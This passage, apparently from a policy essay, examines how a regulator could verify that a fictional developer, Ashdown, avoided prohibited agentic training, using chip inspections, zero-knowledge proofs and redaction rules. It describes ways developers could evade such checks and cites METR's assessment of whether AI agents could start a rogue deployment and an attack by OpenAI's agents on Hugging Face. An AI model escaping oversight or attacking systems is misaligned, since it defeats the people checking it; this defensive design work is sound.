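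For chips at undeclared sites, Shavit proposes a register of owners and random physical inspections. If the world had ten million AI chips, a 90 per cent chance of catching a run somewhat smaller than Ashdown's within a month of its end would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. Shavit thinks 232 inspectors could do this, which is fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the number of inspections rises steeply as the run gets smaller, and Shavit accepts that the system can't police small training jobs, including the fine-tuning of existing models. A developer could therefore turn an existing model into an agent with little risk of being caught by these inspections. The regulator would have to rely more on whistleblowers and interviews with staff.

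### What exists so far

| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Spot checks of fine-tuning (Jin and colleagues) | Working code, tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters |
| Weight snapshots by AI chips (Shavit) | A design; many chips already sold lack the security features it needs |
| Taps at the edge of a data centre (Cankaya and colleagues) | A software simulation that handled 39 megabits a second; a typical link carries 100 gigabits |
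| Working out from traffic between chips which program ran (Baker and colleagues) | Unsolved |
| Facility with three clusters (Cankaya) | A design |
| Memory wiping (Cankaya) | Early experiments by the engineering firm Amodo Design |

Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration tap in a few months. One that could withstand a hostile government would take much longer, because security specialists would first have to try to break it.

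Ashdown and its regulator can start with a simpler arrangement. They are subject to the same laws and can probably agree on a commercial chip, so a locked room in a neutral data centre may be enough. Ashdown could begin sending Merkle roots with its next training run, since this takes almost no resources. It would also need to save enough checkpoints for the facility to re-run parts of the training.

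## Proving facts about training with zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let Ashdown keep its data, settings and grader on its own premises, instead of bringing them to a room that other people help to guard so that its training can be re-run. Ashdown runs a long calculation on its secret records and sends the regulator the result, a file that can be as small as 9 kilobytes. The regulator checks the file on an ordinary computer and learns that a particular statement about the records is true, but nothing else about them. No chip maker or neutral data centre has to hold the secrets, so the method appeals to rival states as well as companies. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. Researchers have proved complete training runs only for very simple models, and the most detailed design for large ones leaves out reinforcement learning.

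### How a proof can hide its evidence

Suppose Ashdown trained a small model on 50 billion tokens. The regulator knows the total and wants to check that Ashdown's declared data sources account for all of it. Ashdown wants to hide the mix, which is 30 billion tokens of web text, 15 billion of contracts and 5 billion of court filings. It splits each figure at random into two parts and writes the parts on separate sheets. Sums keep only the last two digits, so 82 + 48 gives 30.

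| | Web text | Contracts | Court filings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet A | 82 | 41 | 9 | 32 |
| Sheet B | 48 | 74 | 96 | 18 |
| Secret figures | 30 | 15 | 5 | 50 |

Ashdown seals each sheet in an envelope and announces the two totals, 32 and 18. The regulator checks that the totals add up to 50, then flips a coin to choose which envelope to open. It checks the total of the sheet inside and leaves the other envelope sealed.

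This small protocol has the three properties that every zero-knowledge proof needs. Completeness means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the regulator accepts it. This is different from completeness of records, so a proof system can have this property even if Ashdown has left an entire training run out of its records.

Soundness means that a false statement almost always fails. If Ashdown's figures really added up to 60, at least one of the announced totals would be wrong, and the regulator would have at least a 50 per cent chance of opening that envelope. After 20 rounds with new splits, Ashdown's chance of getting away with it would be less than one in a million. (A real protocol would also check that every round used the same secret figures.)

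Zero knowledge means the regulator learns only that the statement is true. A single sheet contains random numbers, and the regulator could have made up a similar one without Ashdown's help.

Practical systems use cryptographic commitments instead of envelopes. Most also replace the coin with a number computed from the commitments, so the developer can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later. Practical systems turn the calculation into a long list of equations, called a circuit, that the secret values must satisfy.

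Ashdown should be careful when buying such a system. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, warn that people in the cryptocurrency industry often use "zero-knowledge" for proofs that are merely short. A short proof saves the regulator time but may not hide anything.

### Procedure, records and behaviour

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts 27 studies by whether they prove how a model was trained, what it scored on a test, or how it produced a particular answer. For an inspection, it is more useful to group proofs about scores and answers together and to treat proofs of facts about the records as a separate category.

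| Subject | Example of a statement | Claims it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | This training procedure, run on this data, produced these weights | 4 |
| Records | No rewarded episode in these logs had more than one response | 2 and 3 |
| Behaviour | These weights score 82 per cent on this test | None |

A proof about records is of little use without a proof about procedure, because Ashdown could otherwise prove true facts about the logs of another model. None of these statements supports claim 1, that the job register is complete, because a proof covers only the data Ashdown has committed to and can't reveal a hidden run.

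### Proofs of small training runs

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, formally defined this kind of proof and built one for logistic regression, a simple model that predicts yes-or-no outcomes. Their training run used 4 gigabytes of data and took about a second. The proof took 518 seconds, plus 3,690 seconds for checks on the data. A developer could reuse those checks for another model trained on the same data. Policharla (2024), in a summary with the same title, puts the overhead at about 4,000-fold.

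Proving is slow partly because of the arithmetic. Proof systems usually work with whole numbers that wrap around at a very large value, much as the sheets wrapped around at 100. Training uses fractions, and the rounding after each multiplication is awkward to express as equations. When Garg and colleagues ran the same training in the proof system's arithmetic, without proving anything, it took 11.5 seconds instead of one. To handle the rounding, they used a more elaborate version of the envelope trick, which splits a calculation among imaginary participants and reveals the work of a few.

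Neural networks are harder because each training step also calculates how every weight should change (backpropagation). *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system for proving this kind of training. Each proof covers the latest training step and checks the proof before it, so the last one covers the whole run. It is 1.36 megabytes however long the training lasted.

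Making the proofs is slow. The February 2024 version of the paper gives 22 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a later figure of 882 seconds (about 15 minutes). At that speed, proving a million steps one after another would take 28 years.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then send any program that takes the data and weights as input, and the developer returns the program's output with a proof that it is correct. One example is checking whether the training data contains copyrighted work, which could cost as little as $108 for an image classifier.

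This is close to what Ashdown needs, since the auditor's program could count the episodes with more than one response. But ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against tampering with the data beforehand. If Ashdown had bought examples written by a forbidden agent, the proof that it trained on them would still be valid.

In all these systems, the work grows with the number of training steps. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) avoid this by proving that the finished model is close to the best possible one for its data. That may suit a customer who wants a well-trained model, but a rule against agentic training concerns how the developer trained the model, which this proof does not show.

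### Why a proven score can't rule out agentic training

Liang and colleagues published the fastest system of this group in October 2026. Its name is short for "zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models", but it proves how a finished model scores. The auditor first chooses a way of scoring the model, and the developer commits to its weights. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves that

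v = L(f_θ(S))

where S is the set of texts, f_θ is the model with secret weights θ, L is the scoring rule and v is the score.

The system is fast because the proof covers a single pass through the model and no training steps. Liang and colleagues estimate 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added up separate timings of the main operations, run on synthetic numbers for a 512-token text, so a full proof of a real model could take longer.

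| System | What it proves | Model | Making the proof | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | A whole training run | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | 70 minutes | 27 seconds |
| Kaizen | Every training step | 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per step | About 0.1 seconds for the whole run |
| ZkAudit | Every training step, then an audit | 3.5 million parameters | 48 to 328 seconds per image, depending on precision | 0.01 seconds per proof |
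| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds | Under half a second |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | Under half a second |

The formula does not depend on how the developer arrived at θ. As with the enclave evaluations, a model trained on ten-step tasks with tools could get the same score as one trained on single responses, and the proof would be valid for both.

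Testing agent skills wouldn't solve this. A low score might mean only that Ashdown had trained its agent with different tools, and a high score might come from imitating expert records, which the rule may allow. Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificate as a guarantee of a model's provenance. A bank could still use the certificate to confirm how accurately Ashdown's model reads contracts.

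### When the statement gives away the recipe

A zero-knowledge proof can hide all its evidence but still reveal secrets through the statement it proves. In Garg and colleagues' method, the verifier needs the number of training steps, the architecture, the learning rate and the batch size to check a proof. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, object that proofs of training generally hide the data and weights but not the training process, which is often a trade secret. The proof or the program that checks it contains the process, and the circuit follows the model's architecture. Extending such a system to Ashdown's reinforcement learning in the same way would put the grader in the circuit too.

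Balan and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the proofs in private and issue certificates. This would keep Ashdown's settings from its competitors, but the regulator would still receive them, and Ashdown would again depend on confidentiality law. Rival states would gain very little from this arrangement.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published in June, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a better method, in which the description of the training is also a secret input. The developer writes a private training specification, which lists every operation in a training step, and gives the inspector only its hash. The program that checks the training against the specification is public and the same for every developer. The inspector can therefore confirm, without reading the specification, that the training followed it, and learns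 little about the model except its number of layers and rough size.

### The protocol with a private specification

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is for pretraining, and it works like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes h = H(H(spec) ‖ R(w₀) ‖ R(data) ‖ H(claims)). H is a hash, R is a Merkle root, w₀ is the starting weights, and spec is the private specification. The claims are promises about the run, such as a limit on computing power or the absence of reinforcement learning.
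2. The inspector picks random examples from the committed data. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that the step followed the specification. This ties the specification to a program that actually runs.
3. During training, the chips hash six sets of values in every layer at every step. Taps on the cables between servers hash the traffic independently, because otherwise the developer could commit to a run that never took place.
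4. The inspector commits to a secret random number before training and reveals it only once the developer can no longer change its commitments. The number determines which steps and values to check.
5. The developer repeats the chosen calculations on its own chips and feeds the intermediate values into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a simulated computer that proves it ran a program correctly. The machine checks that the values match the commitments and follow from one another according to the specification.

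The inspector receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes, which takes milliseconds to check. The proof covers a random sample of 4,605 values from each set. If at least 1 per cent of the values in a set are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10⁻²⁰. If only 0.1 per cent are wrong, the chance rises to about 1 per cent, and reducing it to 10⁻²⁰ would take a sample ten times as large.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model. Most of the increase comes from deterministic training, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6 per cent on sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 per cent on sequences of 8,192. If the estimate held, Ashdown's $24 million run would cost $0.5 million to $2.4 million more. But the slowdown grows with sequence length, and contracts are long, so Ashdown's costs might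 rise by more than 10 per cent.

### Why the estimates differ so much

A year before this proposal, Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. That estimate and the 2 to 10 per cent figure are for different levels of assurance.

The lower figure mostly covers the work of keeping records that an inspector can challenge later. Proving the challenged parts costs extra, but there are few of them. For a $100 million run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 larger checks and 10 proofs of complete steps, for about $326,000 in total.

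Proving every step of that run would still cost about 14 times as much as the training. They estimate that proving one complete step would cost about $14,000, while an average step costs $1,000 to train. Each proof would check only a sample of the values in the step, and checking every value would cost roughly 100,000 times more than that. The new design is cheap because the developer proves very little of the run, and it relies on developers not knowing in advance which parts they will have to prove.

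That trade-off is reasonable for catching a developer that used far more computing power than it declared, since the excess would show up in many places. It gives less protection against a short burst of forbidden training. If 20 of the 100,000 steps were false, 10,000 checks at random steps would have an 86 per cent chance of including at least one false step, and inspectors would detect the falsehood only if they checked an incorrect value within that step.

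Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for chips designed specially for verification. I would treat the 36 months as a target, because they also list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation in the arithmetic that AI chips use. Kaizen proves it in whole-number arithmetic, but nobody has done it in the chips' own arithmetic for a language model, even one with only a million parameters. If it turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The taps are also a problem, because nobody yet has an open design that hashes traffic at 400 gigabits a second, and because taps between servers miss what passes between the chips inside one.

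### The missing reinforcement learning

The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, the stage that Ashdown's rule is about. As with re-runs, the obstacle is that the developer can't commit in advance to responses the model hasn't written yet.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sketch an extension in which the developer would commit to the random numbers used to choose each word, as with a re-run, and the proof would show that the model, given those numbers, wrote the recorded responses. A grader that follows fixed rules could go into the private specification, so Ashdown could keep its reward design secret. If the grader is a trained model, the developer would also need a record of how it trained the grader. The researchers recommend starting with fixed rules, such as rewarding a program that passes its tests.

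One promise a developer could make in step 1 is that it used no reinforcement learning. Ashdown couldn't make this promise because it did use reinforcement learning, with one response per task, which the law allows. It therefore needs to prove the narrower claim that none of its reinforcement learning was agentic, and only the extension could do that.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

Chips round their results, and proof systems handle this differently. Kaizen and ZkAudit prove a whole-number version of the training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would write equations for the chip's own rounding, using about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition.

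*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) describes a proof in which both sides calculate only approximately. If C(x) is the exact result and y is the developer's answer, the error is |y − C(x)|. The verifier accepts an honest proof when the error is at most a small threshold Δ₀, and rejects any proof with high probability when the error exceeds a larger threshold Δ. The proof gives no guarantee about errors in between.

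A dishonest developer could use a little of the allowed error at every stage until the final answer was badly wrong. Das and colleagues prevent this by setting the limits backwards from the start of the calculation, so that a large error in the answer almost always exceeds the limit at some check. They also give a version that hides the secret inputs. Their result is a theorem, and nobody has applied it to training yet. The precision it requires grows with the number of stages in the calculation, so a developer would probably have to prove each training step separately.

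Still, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a shortcut of this general kind might reduce the computation needed for the most demanding part of their proofs by a factor of 10 to 100.

### Faulty circuits

A proof system can be mathematically sound while the circuit contains a mistake. If an engineer leaves out an equation, a developer may be able to prove something false, and the regulator's software will accept it. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, note that attackers have already exploited missing equations in working systems to forge transactions. The regulator sees only the proof, so it has no other evidence to investigate if the proof is forged.

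Engineers have reason to remove equations because each one slows the proof and many are redundant. Suppose a circuit requires that x + y = 10 and that x and y are each between 0 and 10. Either range check follows from the other two conditions, so an engineer can safely delete one, but deleting both would let a dishonest developer claim that x is 15 and y is −5. Xue and colleagues built a tool that removes a check only when the remaining equations imply it. On their test circuits, which run finished models rather than train them, it removed 25.5 per cent of the equations on average and cut proving time by about a third.

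A public checking program helps here because outside experts can look for mistakes in it, which they couldn't do with a circuit that revealed Ashdown's architecture. The regulator should also test the program on invented training runs that break the rule, and pay a reward to anyone who gets it to accept a false proof.

### Writing "agentic" as a formula

A person can inspect training records with only a general idea of what agentic training looks like, but a proof system requires a formula. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, every promise must be a function that a program can compute from the committed data.

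Ashdown's promise can use the enclave checker's counts of responses (Tᵢ) and outside actions (Aᵢ) in each rewarded episode:

Σᵢ [(Tᵢ − 1) + Aᵢ] = 0

Every episode has at least one response, so no term in the total can be negative. The total is zero only if every episode had exactly one response and no outside action. A proof could carry the total from one training step to the next and fail as soon as the total rose above zero.

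The formula is simple, but someone has to define an episode and an outside action precisely enough for a program to count them. Hu and colleagues' method of cutting long tasks into single steps would pass, because each step counts as its own episode. The enclave checker's rule of joining prompts that continue one another could catch this, but someone would first have to define "continues". An inspector might notice that two prompts belong to the same task even though they share hardly any words, but a fixed rule about shared words would miss this.

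One way around this is to run a classifier, a program trained to recognise parts of longer tasks, inside the proof. Ashdown would prove that the classifier flagged fewer than an agreed share of its prompts. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, the classifier is public and the developer refers to it in its promises before training, so Ashdown could rewrite its prompts until they passed. ZkAudit's order is safer because the auditor can send the classifier after the developer has committed to its data. This works well only once, because Ashdown has to run the classifier to produce the proof and will know how to evade it when it trains its next model.

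The limit on flagged episodes also needs care, because any classifier will flag some innocent prompts. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, about 500 of Ashdown's 50,000 episodes will be flagged even if none are forbidden. Almost every honest developer would fail under a limit of zero, while a limit of 2 per cent would leave Ashdown room for several hundred forbidden episodes. The regulator could ask for the numbers of the flagged episodes along with the proof, and have an inspector read a sample of those episodes.

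### A cheaper proof about the logs

Ashdown could use the formula before anyone works out how to prove reinforcement learning. It would commit to its reward logs and prove only that the total is zero for those logs, not that the training took place as recorded. The regulator would see none of the tasks, responses or scores.

This should be affordable. If each of the 50,000 log entries is 20 kilobytes, matching them to the commitments with SHA-256 requires about 120 billion equations. At the speed and price that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, this would take one GPU about 33 hours and cost around $65. Searching the entries for tool calls would add to the cost, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of proving the training.

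Like an enclave's answer, such a proof doesn't show that the logs were true to begin with, so the regulator would still have to re-run samples. The proof's advantage over an enclave is that Ashdown can't forge it by breaking into a chip, but an enclave can run a program that Ashdown isn't allowed to read. The regulator could therefore ask for a proof that the logs meet the published definitions and use an enclave for any detection methods it wants to keep secret.

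## Reporting the result without revealing the recipe

Each answer the regulator receives reveals something about Ashdown's records, however well a proof or an enclave protects the records themselves. A series of answers that each look harmless can together reveal a secret.

### How ten answers can reveal a setting

Suppose Ashdown's grader subtracts a penalty when the model misses a clause in a contract. The inspector knows only that the penalty is a multiple of 0.001 from 0 to 1.023, which leaves 1,024 possible values. The inspector may ask yes-or-no questions and choose each one after hearing the previous answer.

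Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to identify a penalty that could be any of 1,024 values, from 0.000 to 1.023 in steps of 0.001. Suppose the penalty is 0.347. The first question is whether it is at least 0.512, and the answer is no, which leaves 512 values. The второй question is whether it is at least 0.256, and the answer is yes, which leaves 256. The third is whether it is at least 0.384, and the answer is no, which leaves 128. Each answer halves the number of values, so only 0.347 is left after the tenth. In general, k questions with m possible answers each can distinguish at most mᵏ values.

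The inspector might ask some of these questions for good reasons, such as checking whether the penalty is large enough to discourage tool calls. The questions could also come from different inspectors. If Ashdown keeps the same penalty for three years, four questions a year are enough to reveal it, so the regulator should keep a running count across inspections.

There are several defences, and each makes cheating harder to detect.

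If the two sides fix all ten thresholds in advance, the answers can only place the penalty in one of eleven bands, each about 93 values wide. A neutral reviewer should also check that every question relates to one of the four claims. Otherwise an inspector could ask for the penalty's binary digits one by one, which works just as well when the questions are fixed in advance. The drawback of a fixed list is that inspectors can't follow up on a surprise unless the agreement already allows it.

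Limiting the number of questions leaves some kinds of cheating unchecked. If the regulator knows twelve ways to disguise an agentic episode but may test for only six, chosen at random, a developer using one of the twelve has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection even if the tests are perfect.

The regulator could instead run all twelve tests and report only whether any of them found something. But a positive result wouldn't show inspectors where to look, and each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test wrongly flags an honest developer 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the combined result will be wrong for about 22 per cent of honest developers. Making the tests less sensitive would fix that but would miss more real violations.

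Pooling results across developers protects each of them better but gives the public less information. A bank told that four out of five developers passed doesn't know which one to avoid. Small pools can also reveal individual figures. If the regulator publishes the total computing power of two developers, each can subtract its own figure to get the other's.

Coarse answers hide small violations as well as small details of the recipe. If the checker rounds the number of flagged episodes to the nearest 500, a developer with 249 forbidden episodes gets the same answer as one with none.

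Ashdown doesn't need all these defences for every record. Exact episode counts would hardly help a competitor, so the checker can report them to the regulator as they are. The fixed lists and coarse answers are worth their drawbacks for questions about the reward design and the data filters.

### Three reports from one inspection

The regulator needs more detail than the public does, and Ashdown needs enough to challenge a mistake. One inspection should therefore produce three reports.

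| Report | Reader | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | Ashdown | Each finding and the records behind it | Detection methods that the regulator will use again |
| Full report | The regulator and anyone who hears an appeal | All the findings, the evidence for them, the closing record and any disagreement among the inspectors | Parts of the recipe that no finding depends on |
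| Public summary | Everyone | The rule, the definitions, the verdict on each claim, the limits of the check and the effect of any redactions | Code, settings, tasks and any count that would reveal them |

Ashdown should see the private report so that it can correct factual errors before the regulator publishes anything. Someone who has read the full report should then check each sentence of the public summary against it, because an accurate summary can still mislead.

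Anthropic's reporting shows how a company can disclose a result without revealing its recipe. In August 2026, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

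### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a similar process, with private reports to the companies and a public one. It assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR non-public information about how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning.

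METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the report. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

The report concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but couldn't have made it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the depth of access made it possible to put a limit on the risk without the caveats earlier projects needed.

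Readers couldn't see what the companies had removed, so METR stated at the top of its report that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the conclusions. Without that statement, readers would have had to guess whether the missing passages contradicted the published ones.

METR also disclosed its compromises, including that any company could leave the project without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. A reader therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If companies with bad results tend to leave, the published report will look too reassuring even if every sentence in it is true. Ashdown's regulator can avoid this by announcing each inspection when it starts.

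METR says its choice of which redactions to mention was subjective. It mentioned only those it considered highly relevant to its conclusions, and some details that supported its main points were removed without a note. METR depends on good relations with the companies, which made it more hesitant to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to the main findings. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which spared them some embarrassment but made the report less useful to anyone choosing between them.

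A regulator with legal powers can contest more redactions because it doesn't need an invitation to return. It would still have to decide which omissions matter, and it should write down its criteria for deciding before it sees the redactions.

### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters cited two people familiar with the talks in reporting that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared that the findings could reveal trade secrets.

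*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control on 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't seek to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

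These positions are compatible with the public promises only if "editorial control" covers conclusions but not evidence. The agreement between Anthropic and METR, announced two days after the Reuters story, leaves the same ambiguity. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes reports that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic explained that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

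A company can also influence a report without redacting it. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face and published their findings in August. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) says they spent six days at OpenAI and examined more than a thousand logs. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They said that, apart from exclusions they had identified, nothing relevant to their conclusions was missing.

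Some of those changes may have made the report fairer, but a statement about redactions doesn't cover them. Ashdown should therefore send all its comments on a draft in writing, and the regulator should keep them with the full report. If a comment leads to a change in a finding, the public summary should mention it.

### When the secret is also the evidence

One of Reuters' sources said that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Ashdown would face this overlap if its grader contained both a valuable scoring method and a prohibited call to an outside tool. Blacking out the grader would protect the method but also hide the violation, and the public could not tell from the redaction whether there was one.

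METR's November assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research shows how hard the overlap is to resolve. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence and, according to METR, said it did so to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That reason is partly commercial, but someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might also want the information kept secret. But outsiders would need this kind of information to check METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

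According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), a British House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic on 27 November, giving it a week to supply the full report or justify each redaction. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In its reply, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic gave one general reason for all the redactions and accepted that they make METR's work hard for others to verify.

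The committee's chair answered the same day. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) acknowledged that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said Anthropic could still give the committee a confidential copy and asked for one by 11 December. The distinction is sound, and it is the reason for having a full report as well as a public one. But Anthropic would have to trust the committee not to publish it, because British courts can't punish Parliament for what it publishes.

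Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a broader case for publishing the evidence. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims that an auditor can clearly confirm or refute. Cotra argues that if evaluators publish only their judgements, nobody can use them to develop better standards. This argument is weaker for Ashdown's inspection, since counting responses in an episode requires little judgement, but it still applies to harder decisions, such as whether two prompts belong to the same task. The regulator could publish invented examples of those decisions without revealing any of Ashdown's prompts.

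### Remedies for redactions

A neutral reviewer can read the hidden passages and tell the public whether they change the verdict. METR has done something similar for Anthropic's risk reports. It read drafts with and without redactions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and its March 2026 review discussed the redactions planned for the public version. Such a reviewer can tell which passages contain secrets and which are only embarrassing, provided that the company doesn't choose or pay the reviewer. But this means one more person knows part of the recipe, so Ashdown's reviewer should see only the disputed passages and enough of the report to understand them.

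Giving a reason for each redaction takes less effort and makes blanket claims harder. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato described what METR had redacted, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of the redactions had affected the conclusions. But a reason can itself give away a secret, and METR found some of the November redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

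California's redaction rules require a justification, but a free-form one can be vague and still reveal some of what was redacted. Ashdown's regulator could limit that leak by using four fixed labels for redactions: trade secret, third-party secret, national security and inspection method. Next to each label, the public summary would state which claim the redacted passage concerns and whether the verdict depends on that passage.

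Time limits can end redactions that were justified only when the report came out. A method loses value as competitors discover it, so the regulator could publish the redacted passage after two years unless Ashdown showed that it was still secret and valuable. With the first summary, the regulator could publish a hash of the full report combined with a long random number, so that any later edits could be detected. A developer tempted to hide a violation behind a redaction would know that it might become public. Delayed publication doesn't help customers who are deciding now whether to buy the model, so the regulator should never delay the verdict itself.

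Giving the inspector a right to state that access was insufficient reveals less about the recipe than any other remedy. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. An inspector also needs to be able to say that the developer refused to show it something. Ashdown shouldn't be able to edit or delay that statement, although it may add a reply. A developer with something to hide would rather have a report of poor access than a failed inspection, so the regulator should refuse to certify the model until Ashdown provides the evidence.

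### Wording the verdict

A report that inspectors "found no evidence of agentic training" could describe a thorough search or none at all. The verdict should state what the inspectors checked and what they could have missed. Suppose Ashdown has committed to its records throughout the training of its next model. A pass could read:

> Ashdown passes. The evidence supports all four claims for the model with the fingerprint below. We checked the structure of every rewarded episode and re-ran a random sample of the reward training. If a tenth of that training had false records, our sample had at least a 95 per cent chance of including one. The computing power we could not account for was below the agreed limit, but a hidden job could have used it. None of the redactions affects this verdict.

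The 95 per cent covers only the sampling, so the full report should also state how often a re-run fails to expose a false record. METR's November assessment has a similar limit. Brinsa reports that the assessment's main estimate of the speed-up was 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 that covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing an assumption about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also said that its team wasn't unanimous, and Ashdown's inspectors should disclose it if one of them would have reached a different verdict.

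A fail needs enough detail for Ashdown to answer it and for customers to judge how serious it is:

> Ashdown fails because claim 3 is false. In at least one job, Ashdown rewarded the model for tasks with more than one step. These made up between 1 and 10 per cent of its rewarded episodes. Ashdown has seen the records and disputes our reading of them, and we attach its reply. We have not published the records because they contain trade secrets. A neutral reviewer has read them and agrees that they support this finding.

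The range from 1 to 10 per cent is coarse, but it distinguishes a few stray episodes from a large part of the training. The text also leaves out whether Ashdown broke the rule on purpose. Training records seldom settle that, and the regulator can decide it separately after hearing from the people involved.

An inconclusive verdict has to give its cause, because lost records, a faulty test and a refusal reflect very differently on the developer. After a refusal, it could read:

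> We could not determine whether claim 3 is true. Ashdown declined to show us a program used in the reward training, and the other evidence it offered was not enough to decide the question. This is not a finding that Ashdown broke the rule, but Ashdown may not describe the model as having passed. We will reopen the inspection if Ashdown provides the program.

If Ashdown does so and the verdict changes, the regulator should leave the first version online. METR did this in May 2026 after revising its assessment of part of an Anthropic risk report, publishing the original and updated reviews together, each with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also tries to mark every conclusion that draws on non-public evidence, so readers can tell which ones they have to take on trust.

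## A worked inspection from first request to verdict

Ashdown is about to train a successor to its contract-reading model, and its regulator wants to inspect the new model before it goes on sale. The old model would be a poor subject for inspection because Ashdown made no commitments while training it. Every figure below about Ashdown's jobs, costs, schedule and records is invented, but figures credited to named works are real.

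### The run and the disputed log

Ashdown has 4,000 chips. Its job register covers 125 days, or 12 million chip-hours, and lists 62 jobs. Four jobs produce the model: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and two stages of reinforcement learning. Together they use 9.6 million chip-hours and cost $24 million. The other 58 jobs are trials and use 2.1 million chip-hours.

The first reinforcement learning stage rewards the model for 30,000 answers about contracts, and the second for 20,000 answers about invoices. Together they take up 2 per cent of the run, or 192,000 chip-hours. Ashdown declares that each of the 50,000 episodes was a single response with no outside action.

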